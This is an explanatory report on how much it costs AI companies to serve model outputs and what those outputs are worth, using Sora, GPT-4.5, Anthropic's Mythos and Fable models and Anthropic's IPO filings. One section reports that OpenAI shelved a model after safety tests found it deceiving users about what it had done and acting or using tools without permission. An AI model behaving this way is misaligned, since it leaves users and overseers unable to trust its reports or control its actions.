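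Companies have reason to economise here, and Anthropic's safeguard plans from 2024 show how. The plans, which were not binding, described a system in which a small model would scan content "quickly and economically" and pass anything suspicious to a more advanced one. If the small model costs a tenth as much per conversation and passes on one conversation in fifty, the whole system costs 12 per cent of what it would cost to check everything with the advanced model:

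0.1 + (1 ÷ 50) = 0.12

Here a company does weigh the cost of an output against its value, though the output is a safety check rather than an answer for a customer.

Safety work can also take chips away from other uses or leave them idle. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, while it strengthened its safeguards. That decision doesn't show how OpenAI weighs the compute cost of ordinary answers.

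### How much the silence on cost proves

Product teams may well consider cost even though the safety policies contain no cost test. Companies wrote these policies to manage rare and extreme dangers, and Anthropic explicitly focuses its own on catastrophic risks. The policies don't cover most of the decisions that control spending on inference, such as prices, quotas and rerouting. Anthropic also acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Somebody in the company is therefore weighing those priorities, but the policy doesn't describe how.

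Some of the evidence is also confidential. Anthropic plans to give outside experts versions of its Risk Reports with few or no redactions to review. The experts may publish their criticisms but not proprietary details, such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size". A reviewer could therefore know what a model costs to run but be unable to tell the public.

OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases and any other decisive facts about a model's development or capabilities. Running cost arguably falls into neither category, so OpenAI could keep this promise without revealing that cost had decided a release. It may also redact the published results to protect its intellectual property. System cards can omit running cost too, because a report on performance and safety tests can be complete without a figure for energy or chip time.

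OpenAI handles energy policy separately from model safety. Its public policy agenda, released in June, groups energy with infrastructure, apart from the section on frontier models (OpenAI, 2026). For such a company, energy is often a question of supply, because it needs enough power for its data centres whichever models it runs. That is a reasonable way to organise a policy agenda, but it leaves no obvious place to ask whether a particular model is worth the electricity it uses.

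Companies may apply a cost test in private, but without a written rule they can change it at any time, or suspend it for a popular product, without telling anyone. By contrast, Anthropic must publish any change to its written safety policy by the day the change takes effect, and roughly once a year it commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

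OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a safety rule overriding a model's usefulness. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI had reasons to expect the model to be valuable. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that it was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Zeff's Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that it was also better at writing than earlier OpenAI models.

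The problems appeared in tests of alignment, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Zeff describes the cancellation as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

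None of the stated reasons concerns the cost of running the model. OpenAI had already paid to develop it, so releasing it would have left the company better off if each answer earned more than it cost to run. By that calculation, scrapping a more capable model was expensive. The decision is consistent with a fixed limit on risk, under which a model's usefulness can't make up for a failed safety test.

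The failures would also have made the outputs less valuable. If an agent's account of its own work is unreliable, the user has to check everything, which takes up some of the time the agent saved. Alignment tests therefore partly measure the value of a model's outputs, even though OpenAI uses them to judge safety.

The decision is still weak evidence of how much weight OpenAI gives to cost, because once the model had failed its safety tests, the company didn't need to ask whether its answers would earn back what they cost to produce. Products that were safe enough to release but expensive to run are better evidence.

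## What companies did when outputs were expensive to produce

OpenAI's video app Sora is the best-documented example of a company withdrawing a product that was expensive to run. Sora made short clips from written descriptions, and users could add their own likeness and share the result. The app came out at the end of September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for the API, which developers used to buy clips.

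### What Sora cost to run

Two published figures for Sora's daily cost differ fifteen-fold. Forbes published the higher one in November 2025, and Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* repeats the calculation. Forbes combined an estimate by Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, with assumptions about how much people used the app:

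- A ten-second clip takes about 40 minutes of chip time.
- At just under $2 an hour, that costs about $1.30.
- If a quarter of 4.5 million users post ten clips a day, Sora produces about 11.3 million clips.
- The total is nearly $15 million a day, or $5.4 billion a year.

The estimated cost of $1.30 per clip looks plausible. OpenAI charged developers $1 for a ten-second clip, so the estimate is about right if it sold clips at or slightly below cost. Bench tests of the open model HunyuanVideo also imply at least 19 minutes of chip time for a clip of a little over five seconds, or about 38 minutes for two clips. Sora is a different model, so the tests support only the rough size of the estimate.

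The lower figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported after the closure that Sora cost about $1 million a day. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day and $1 million for about 0.77 million. Most of the gap probably comes from the number of users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, the Journal reported that the app grew to about a million users and then fell to around 500,000. Forbes's other assumptions give these results with the Journal's user numbers:

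| Number of users | Clips a day | Cost a day at $1.30 a clip |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million (Forbes's assumption) | 11.3 million | about $15 million |
| 1 million (the Journal's peak) | 2.5 million | about $3.3 million |
| 500,000 (the Journal, before closure) | 1.25 million | about $1.6 million |

The last row is close to the reported $1 million, and slightly fewer or cheaper clips would account for the difference. Forbes may therefore have been right about the cost of a clip but wrong about how many clips people made, although the two reports may count users differently. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) still gave the older total of $15 million a day when OpenAI announced the closure, after the app's popularity had faded.

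PetaPixel puts Sora's total revenue at $1.4 million. Over the six months from launch to announcement, that is about $8,000 a day, less than 1 per cent of the Journal's figure of $1 million a day. Some outlets call the $1 million a cost and others, such as No Film School in *OpenAI’s Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day*, call it a loss, but with so little revenue the two are almost the same.

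### Why OpenAI released Sora and then closed it

OpenAI knew early on that Sora didn't pay for itself. In October 2025, Altman wrote in *Sora update #1* that people were making far more clips than expected, many of them "for very small audiences", and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation". At the end of that month, Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called its economics "completely unsustainable".

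OpenAI also priced Sora clips well below their estimated cost. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Is Reportedly Burning a Ludicrous Amount of Cash on Sora* that users got 30 free clips a day and could buy roughly ten more for $4. At an estimated $1.30 a clip, a user who took all 30 cost OpenAI $39 a day, and each extra clip brought in 40 cents, less than a third of its cost. Peebles warned that the free allowance would have to shrink because OpenAI wouldn't have enough chips as the app grew.

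OpenAI had reasons to release Sora anyway. Many internet companies build an audience first and look for revenue later, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said that in some sense OpenAI was betting on a series of internal start-ups, with Sora as an example. Shortly before the launch, he had written that without more compute OpenAI might have to choose between curing cancer and teaching children. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025) quotes his reply to people who thought the app contradicted this. He said it was also nice to make people smile "and hopefully make some money". A cost test based on the first month's revenue would have stopped the release, but one that counted users' enjoyment or possible future income might have allowed it.

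OpenAI explained little when it closed Sora, in an announcement four sentences long (Fortune, 2026). A spokesperson mentioned growing demand for compute, and Altman said that "we need to concentrate our compute" on automated researchers and companies (quoted in Boing Boing, *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*). The Journal's reporting supports this. According to Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, the Journal found that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products built on its next model, and that it did not close Sora because of its bills or legal problems.

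If Sora's $1 million a day all went on chips at $2 an hour, it paid for 500,000 chip-hours, or about 21,000 chips running around the clock. OpenAI could instead have used those chips to generate about 680 billion tokens of text a day, at 3,000 tokens a second for each server of eight. The tokens would sell for $6.8 million at GPT-4o's list price of $10 per million. That is an upper limit, since it assumes full machines and a buyer for every token. But even a quarter of it would exceed what Sora cost, and Sora was earning almost nothing. The opportunity cost of Sora's chips was therefore probably higher than their rental cost.

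The end of OpenAI's deal with Disney is further evidence that OpenAI was shorter of chips than of money. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but Axios reports that the deal collapsed before any money changed hands. That investment would have covered losses of $1 million a day for more than two and a half years. The comparison is imperfect, because Disney would have been buying a stake in OpenAI rather than subsidising Sora, and OpenAI could probably have raised the same sum from other investors.

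There are several other explanations:

- **Falling interest.** Downloads had dropped 45 per cent by January. This made Sora less valuable, but it also made Sora cheaper to run. 80 Level cites rising operating costs as a factor, which is hard to square with a user base that had halved.
- **Legal and reputational risk.** Sora drew complaints from copyright owners and from the estates of dead celebrities. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* points out that closing it removed this risk before a possible stock market listing. But the complaints began in the first weeks, and OpenAI responded by giving copyright owners more control and by signing the Disney deal.
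- **Competition.** Anthropic was gaining business customers with its coding tools, and OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told employees to pause "side quests".

Competition is hard to separate from the compute explanation because it made OpenAI's chips more valuable elsewhere. Falling interest is also hard to separate from it, since an app with ten times the audience might have earned enough from advertising to keep its chips. The case is good evidence that the cost of outputs can contribute to a withdrawal, but weak evidence that a cost of $1.30 a clip would have led to one if the app had stayed popular.

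### GPT-4.5 and the cheaper alternative

In 2024, OpenAI withdrew an expensive text model from its API. When it released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025, it charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. These prices were 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's, respectively, so a 500-token answer cost 7.5 cents instead of half a cent.

OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as very large and compute-intensive. It said from the start that it hadn't decided whether to keep selling the model to developers long term, because it also needed resources to build future models. Altman said OpenAI had run out of chips, so subscribers paying $200 a month got the model before those paying $20.

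In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and told developers it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API in three months. It said GPT-4.1 matched or outperformed GPT-4.5 on many important tasks, at much lower cost and with less delay. GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for some paying subscribers.

Developers who kept using GPT-4.5 presumably thought its answers were worth more than 7.5 cents each, so it may have passed a cost test on its own. The result can change once a cheaper model exists. Suppose a customer values an answer from GPT-4.5 at 10 cents and one from GPT-4.1 at 9 cents:

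- GPT-4.5: 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 cents of value beyond the price
- GPT-4.1: 9 − 0.4 = 8.6 cents of value beyond the price

The better answer costs 7.1 cents more but is worth only 1 cent more. A cost test is therefore much harder to pass when it compares a model with its nearest substitute than when it compares the model with having no answer.

OpenAI gave cost as a reason for withdrawing GPT-4.5, which makes it stronger evidence than most such decisions. But OpenAI didn't publish how many developers used the model. If few did, its machines would often have been partly idle, which raises the cost of each answer, and OpenAI may have withdrawn it mainly for lack of demand.

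### Did cost keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public?

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It said the restriction was for safety, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. Anthropic said wider access would depend on whether it could build strong enough safeguards.

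Others suspected that Anthropic couldn't afford to serve the model widely. Anthropic had described it as expensive to serve in a draft announcement that leaked before the release. The launch price was also high, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (Cabili, 2026, *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that a lack of compute was limiting access.

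High running costs alone don't explain why Anthropic chose its customers one by one. OpenAI had sold GPT-4.5 to any developer willing to pay $150 per million output tokens, and Anthropic could have limited demand with a similar price. A chip shortage is harder to rule out, because Anthropic's server capacity fell behind demand in 2026, and a company with too few chips might save them for the customers it considers most important.

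Better evidence came in June, when Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions at the same price. Anybody could buy Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only approved organisations could buy Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. The two cost about the same to run, so cost can't be why Anthropic restricted only one of them.

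That comparison supports Anthropic's account of how it treats dangerous abilities, but it doesn't settle what happened in April. By June, Anthropic had better safeguards and was charging less than half as much. If the lower price reflected a lower running cost, either the safeguards or the lower cost could have made a general release possible.

### Fable 5 and the move to credits

Anthropic named capacity as a reason for limiting Fable 5. Fable 5's list price is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the rate for Anthropic's Opus models. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that customers would still get a "lower overall cost per task". That is true whenever Fable 5 finishes a job with less than half the tokens Opus would need. If Opus fails once and has to start again, the two cost about the same.

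Developers paid by the token and got full access on the first day. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, and for them Anthropic announced a temporary arrangement. Fable 5 would be part of their plans until 22 June and would then require usage credits, which customers buy on top of the subscription. Anthropic said it aimed to return the model to the plans "when sufficient capacity allows us to do so". The terms then changed repeatedly:

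| Date in 2026 | Terms for subscribers |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Included in paid plans, with credits required from 23 June |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access after the US government imposes export controls |
| 1 July | Access returns, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly limit |
| 7 to 13 July | Anthropic twice postpones the move to credits, first to 12 July and then to 19 July |
| 20 July | Included in the more expensive plans, for up to half of the weekly limit; cheaper plans need credits |

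The government caused the June suspension, so the suspension is not evidence about cost. Mehta (2026) points out in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that the planned switch to credits in July was Anthropic's own decision.

Subscriptions and credits differ in who bears the cost of one more answer. A subscriber who is below the limit pays nothing extra for another question, so has no reason to ask whether the answer is worth the chip time. Couch's typical day with Claude Code used tokens with a list price of $15 to $20. At twice the Opus rate, the same tokens would list at $30 to $40 a day, or $600 to $800 over twenty working days, whereas Anthropic's Max plans cost $100 or $200 a month. List prices are higher than running costs, but a heavy user of Fable 5 on a fixed fee could easily be unprofitable. Credits charge customers for each answer, so customers in effect apply the cost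 test themselves and stop buying when an answer is worth less to them than its price.

Anthropic backed away from requiring credits for everyone. The company said demand was much higher than expected and that it widened access as more capacity became available, according to *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) that worries about capacity drove the original plan. But he argues that competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made it untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. He also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free enough chips.

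The two explanations are compatible, and the details of the July settlement suggest that capacity was still tight. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, a temporary bonus ended on the same day, which cut subscribers' regular limits by a third. A weekly allowance of 150 units, with 75 available for Fable 5, would have fallen to 100 units, with 50 available for Fable 5. Subscribers on the $20-a-month Pro plan got a single $100 credit, which would pay for about three days of coding at the rate in the example above.

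By December 2026, Anthropic had only partly met its June aim. Its *Claude Fable models on your plan* lists Fable models as a standard part of the Max and Ultra plans and of premium team seats, for up to half of the weekly limit. Pro subscribers and standard team seats still need credits, and the free plan has no access. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it gave Pro subscribers one week of Fable use within their limits, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote* (in German). Anthropic would probably not have made this offer if it had no spare chips, so by then it may have excluded Pro subscribers as much to sell the more expensive plans as because of limited capacity.

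### Caps, paid tiers and smaller models

Companies can also limit expensive use without changing which models they offer. In 2026, Anthropic capped how much customers could use its models at peak hours, when chips are busy and the opportunity cost of an answer is high. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic also schedules its training around these hours to reduce costs.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's caps by promising to double its own limits. Companies have to order chips long before they know how many customers they will have, and OpenAI had bought compute much more aggressively than Anthropic. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and he was willing to lose some customers in the short term. Usage limits therefore depend partly on how many chips a company ordered a year or more earlier, so OpenAI's promise doesn't prove that its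 answers were cheaper to produce.

Another way to limit expensive use is rerouting. OpenAI's GPT-5 came with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question. Free users who reached their limit moved to a smaller version. The potential savings are considerable. If a company charged $50 per million output tokens for its best model and $25 for the next one, and sent 70 per cent of its output tokens to the cheaper model, the average would be

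0.7 × $25 + 0.3 × $50 = $32.50

or 35 per cent less than using the best model for everything. Because the savings come from the easier questions, they can leave the hardest ones with the best model. They can also hurt users when the router misjudges a question.

Companies don't always reroute requests to save money. When Fable 5's safety filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus costs half as much per token, so the change may save Anthropic some chip time, but the filters affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. If those sessions were of ordinary length and Opus handled all of them, the saving at list prices would be at most 2.5 per cent. Anthropic also tells users whenever this happens and says it wants the filters to catch fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the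 purpose isn't to save money.

### Whether to deploy and how to deploy

Some of these decisions determined whether people could use a product at all, and others set the terms.

| Case | Decision | Role of running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, 2026 | Whether: withdrawn | Strong, through demand for the same chips |
| GPT-4.5 in the API, 2025 | Whether: withdrawn | Stated, alongside a cheaper substitute |
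| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Whether: withheld from the public | Disputed; the stated reason was safety |
| Fable 5, 2026 | How: credits and higher-priced plans | Stated as a lack of capacity |
| Sora's free allowance, 2025 | How: daily quota and paid extras | Strong |
| Anthropic's peak-hour caps, 2026 | How: limits by time of day | Strong |
| Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8, 2026 | How: rerouting by topic | Little or none |

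Different observers draw the boundary between the two groups differently. Anthropic saw requiring credits for Fable 5 as a choice about how to sell it. The Decoder argues that Pro subscribers "effectively lose access", since many people who pay $20 a month won't pay by the token as well.

In the clear cases where cost affected a product's availability, the company had already released it. OpenAI knew Sora and GPT-4.5 were expensive when it launched them, and withdrew them when it had a better use for the chips or a cheaper model to offer. In both cases it used prices and quotas first, which makes sense because a company can adjust a quota in a day and learn from it how much people want the product. Closing a product is harder to reverse and upsets partners, such as Disney, which learned of Sora's closure about an hour before the public did.

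None of the cases shows cost stopping a first release, but such decisions would rarely become public. Companies announce launches and sometimes explain withdrawals, but they would probably never announce a model that looked too expensive in internal tests. The known cases therefore likely understate how often cost decides whether a company releases a model.

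## What serving costs the companies and what outputs are worth to users

Sora's closure shows that one product could cost far more than it earned. Outsiders need company accounts to tell whether serving models is profitable in general, and Anthropic's are the most detailed public ones. On 26 October 2026 the company applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, which requires filing audited annual accounts and a description of the business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also included results for the first half of the year, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter.

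### Anthropic's accounts

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, which 吕 (2026) puts at 58 per cent of revenue in *Anthropic更新招股书*. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra, gives revenue as 1.72 times that expense, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. These figures and the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) give an approximate cost for each quarter.

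| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | about $3.4 billion | about $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | loss of $1.7 billion | profit of $1.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's compute spending rose by about 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by about 80 cents between the second and third. The company attributes the change mainly to having to buy compute at short notice. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that this capacity cost $5.0 billion, half of the quarter's compute bill, and that Anthropic pays much less for similar capacity under its multi-year contracts.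 Anthropic names the expense as a main cause of its operating loss.

The loss also includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations with company shares. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that, excluding that charge and pay in shares, the business stayed profitable, with a margin of 15 per cent, down from 19. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026), who read the entire original filing, judged the company's position surprisingly good but wrote that its annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the compute it has promised to buy.

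None of this gives the cost of serving customers, because the compute expense also covers research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing what it sold, at $2.4 billion for the first half of the year. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months. Even if the cost of revenue was all compute, about $6.5 billion, or 73 per cent, went on something else, probably mostly training and experiments.

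Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the same half-year. That can't be right as described, because it exceeds the company's total compute bill. The figure is more likely the whole research budget, including salaries.

### What the 85 per cent margin leaves out

Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from the technology news site The Information, drew attention to the most favourable number in the filing. It matches the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, for the first half of 2026:

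(16.28 − 2.4) ÷ 16.28 = 85 per cent

A year earlier the margin was roughly 12 per cent. Kahn reports that revenue rose 1,300 per cent and the cost of revenue 135 per cent, which implies about $1.16 billion of revenue and $1.02 billion of cost in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's cost of serving a dollar's worth of outputs therefore fell from 88 cents to 15 cents.

Outsiders can't tell why. Anthropic may have learned to produce tokens much more cheaply, or it may have sold more valuable tokens at higher prices. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out that the filing contains no token volumes, no revenue or cost per token, and no figure for how much of the contracted computing capacity is in use. American regulators require oil and gas producers to report their output and the average price and cost of a barrel, and Strauss and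 O'Reilly want the same for tokens. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell which of Anthropic's products earn more than 85 per cent and which lose money.

The 15 cents fits the outside estimates for GPT-4o. Chip rental of about $0.00056 for an answer that sells for $0.005 is 11 per cent of the price. The two figures concern different companies and years, so the match is only weak evidence that those estimates of chip time were not wildly wrong.

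The margin is a poor guide to whether the whole business pays, as three calculations for the same six months show.

| What Anthropic subtracts from first-half revenue | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 85 per cent |
| All compute and infrastructure | 45 per cent |
| All operating costs | −4 per cent |

Most of the difference between 85 and 45 per cent is the cost of developing models, which is closer to a recurring expense than a one-off investment. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. If the company stopped developing new ones, customers would presumably start leaving within months.

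The right margin for a cost test depends on the decision. When Anthropic considers whether to keep selling an existing model, it has already spent the development money, so stopping would save roughly 15 cents on the dollar. When it considers whether to start work on the next model, it can still avoid the development cost, so the test should include it.

Some costs are hard to classify. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the company doesn't disclose what it pays each of them. If those payments fall outside the cost of revenue, selling an output costs more than the 85 per cent margin implies. Some software companies also record the cost of free accounts as marketing, so their margins reflect only the cost of serving paying customers.

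### OpenAI's losses and the cost of free users

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited results for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, received close to half of the $34 billion, including about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue.

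Anthropic spent about $1.04 for every dollar it earned in the first nine months of 2026. The comparison with OpenAI makes Anthropic look better than it should, because the periods differ and Anthropic's margin was poor in early 2025. The companies also have different customers. Sacra reports that 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, mostly paid by businesses, and the rest from subscriptions. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, most of whom pay nothing.

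Neither company publishes what a free user costs, but the figures for a GPT-4o answer allow a rough estimate. Someone who asks ten ordinary questions a day would use

10 × 30 × $0.00056 = $0.17

of chip time a month. A single $20 subscription would pay for more than a hundred such people. If the chips ran ten times less efficiently than Epoch AI assumed, each person would cost $1.70.

Chung and colleagues found that an answer with reasoning took 23 times as much energy as a chat answer from the same model. If chip time rose in the same proportion, a user who asks ten questions a day would cost the company nearly $4 a month. The company's costs therefore depend more on what free users can do than on how many there are, which helps explain why free plans often restrict the stronger models and leave ordinary chat fairly open.

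Free users can also bring in money. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. At 17 cents a month, an ordinary user's chip time would take very little advertising to cover. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, so it can recover the cost only if free users later subscribe or recommend the product at work.

### Paying for chips in advance

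Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft. Payments start when the planes arrive, whether or not anyone buys the seats, and profit depends on filling them at a good price. The comparison fits the third quarter, when compute costs rose 77 per cent, revenue rose 47 per cent, and the second-quarter profit turned into a loss.

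Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months from October 2026. That averages about $17 billion a quarter, as much as the company's revenue in the third quarter. 吕 notes that about $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a partner finding finance. Customers have committed far less. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and many customers can cut their use with little or no notice.

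Contracts like these make the cost of one more answer depend on the time of day. Suppose a company has contracted for 1,000 servers, each with eight chips, at $2 per chip per hour. It pays $384,000 a day however much it uses them. A server running at capacity generates 3,000 tokens a second, or 10.8 million an hour.

At four in the morning, when customers keep only 400 of the servers busy, another 500-token answer costs the company a little more electricity but no more rent. At three in the afternoon, when every server is full, the same answer delays or displaces another customer's. If that customer would have paid $10 per million tokens, the company loses half a cent.

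The company can avoid turning customers away by renting more servers at short notice. Suppose these cost 50 per cent more, at $24 an hour each, and the company has to rent them for the whole day to cover a four-hour peak. Each extra server then costs $576 a day and processes 43.2 million tokens during the peak, which comes to $13.33 per million tokens.

| Circumstances of one more 500-token answer | Cost to the company |
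|---|---|
| Quiet hour, on chips it has already paid for | up to $0.000024 |
| Share of rent if the servers are full all day | $0.00074 |
| Peak hour, displacing a customer at list price | $0.005 |
| Peak hour, on a server rented for the day at a premium | $0.0067 |

The most expensive answer in the table costs about 280 times as much to serve as the cheapest, though the work is identical. It also costs more to serve than its $0.005 price, but a company may accept that loss to keep a customer who also buys at other hours.

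The quiet-hour figure holds only if the chips would otherwise be idle, and an AI developer nearly always has something else to run. At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on work other than serving paying customers, and the company already schedules training around busy hours. Answering a user at night may therefore delay an experiment, particularly a small test that could run on a few hundred servers for an hour. A large training run can't easily use such gaps because it needs thousands of linked chips for weeks.

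Developers also use prices to move work to quiet hours. Anthropic charges less for batch processing, in which customers accept a delayed reply, which lets the company do the work when chips are idle.

Prepaid chips also make it easy to approve a product that later proves too expensive. Once the contract has started, almost any feature looks worthwhile at quiet hours, because the chips cost the same whether or not they are used. But a popular feature increases the number of chips the company needs to order for the following year, and until it places that order, the whole rental cost is avoidable. A feature approved only because it runs on spare capacity should be limited to spare capacity.

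Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases the equipment itself, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat these leases more like investments in equipment. As the leases start, Anthropic's reported profit will partly reflect this change in accounting, so a better margin in 2027 would not necessarily mean that outputs had become cheaper to produce.

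### Why the price of a token misleads

The cost of a finished task depends on the price of a token, how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 at a price per token 20 per cent below its predecessor's. In one test at maximum effort, the setting that lets the model work longest, it still cost about twice as much per task as its predecessor. If the mix of input and output tokens stayed the same, it used about 2.5 times as many tokens per task, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

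Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5 (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Sacra lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If Opus 5 had the same rates as the Opus models on sale in June, $5 and $25, the price per token fell by only 20 per cent, and the rest of the saving would have to come from using about a quarter fewer tokens per task (0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75).

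Anthropic chose which tasks to compare and was trying to sell shares. But a company is legally liable for false statements in a share prospectus, so the figure carries more weight than one in an advertisement. The 40 per cent is also a saving for customers, so it doesn't show how Anthropic's profit changed. Profit per task may have stayed the same if Anthropic passed on all of its efficiency gains, or fallen if it cut prices to fend off competitors. The company estimates that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

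A model that costs more per attempt can cost less per success. Suppose the older model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 25 per cent of the time, while the newer one costs $10 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Each success then costs $20 with the older model and $16.67 with the newer one. A comparison of cost per task that ignored failures would wrongly favour the older model. Maximum effort is also optional, and many users of Fable 5.2 will do better with a lower setting that uses fewer tokens.

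### What people would want in return for giving AI up

The usual way to value a free product is to ask how much money people would need to go without it. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson described an experiment in which American adults chose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a payment. By varying the payment, they estimated that users valued a month of access at $98 on average. With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year.

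Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it, so for a free user it equals the entire value. Someone who would need $98 to give up a chatbot but pays nothing for it adds no revenue, so a cost test based on revenue would value that person's use at zero. This is the most serious weakness of using price to measure value, and it is largest in the products with the most users.

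If the average user asked ten questions a day, the survey estimate of $98 a month would be about 33 cents per answer, nearly 600 times the chip rental for an ordinary GPT-4o reply. Ordinary chat would fail a cost test only if that estimate were several hundred times too high.

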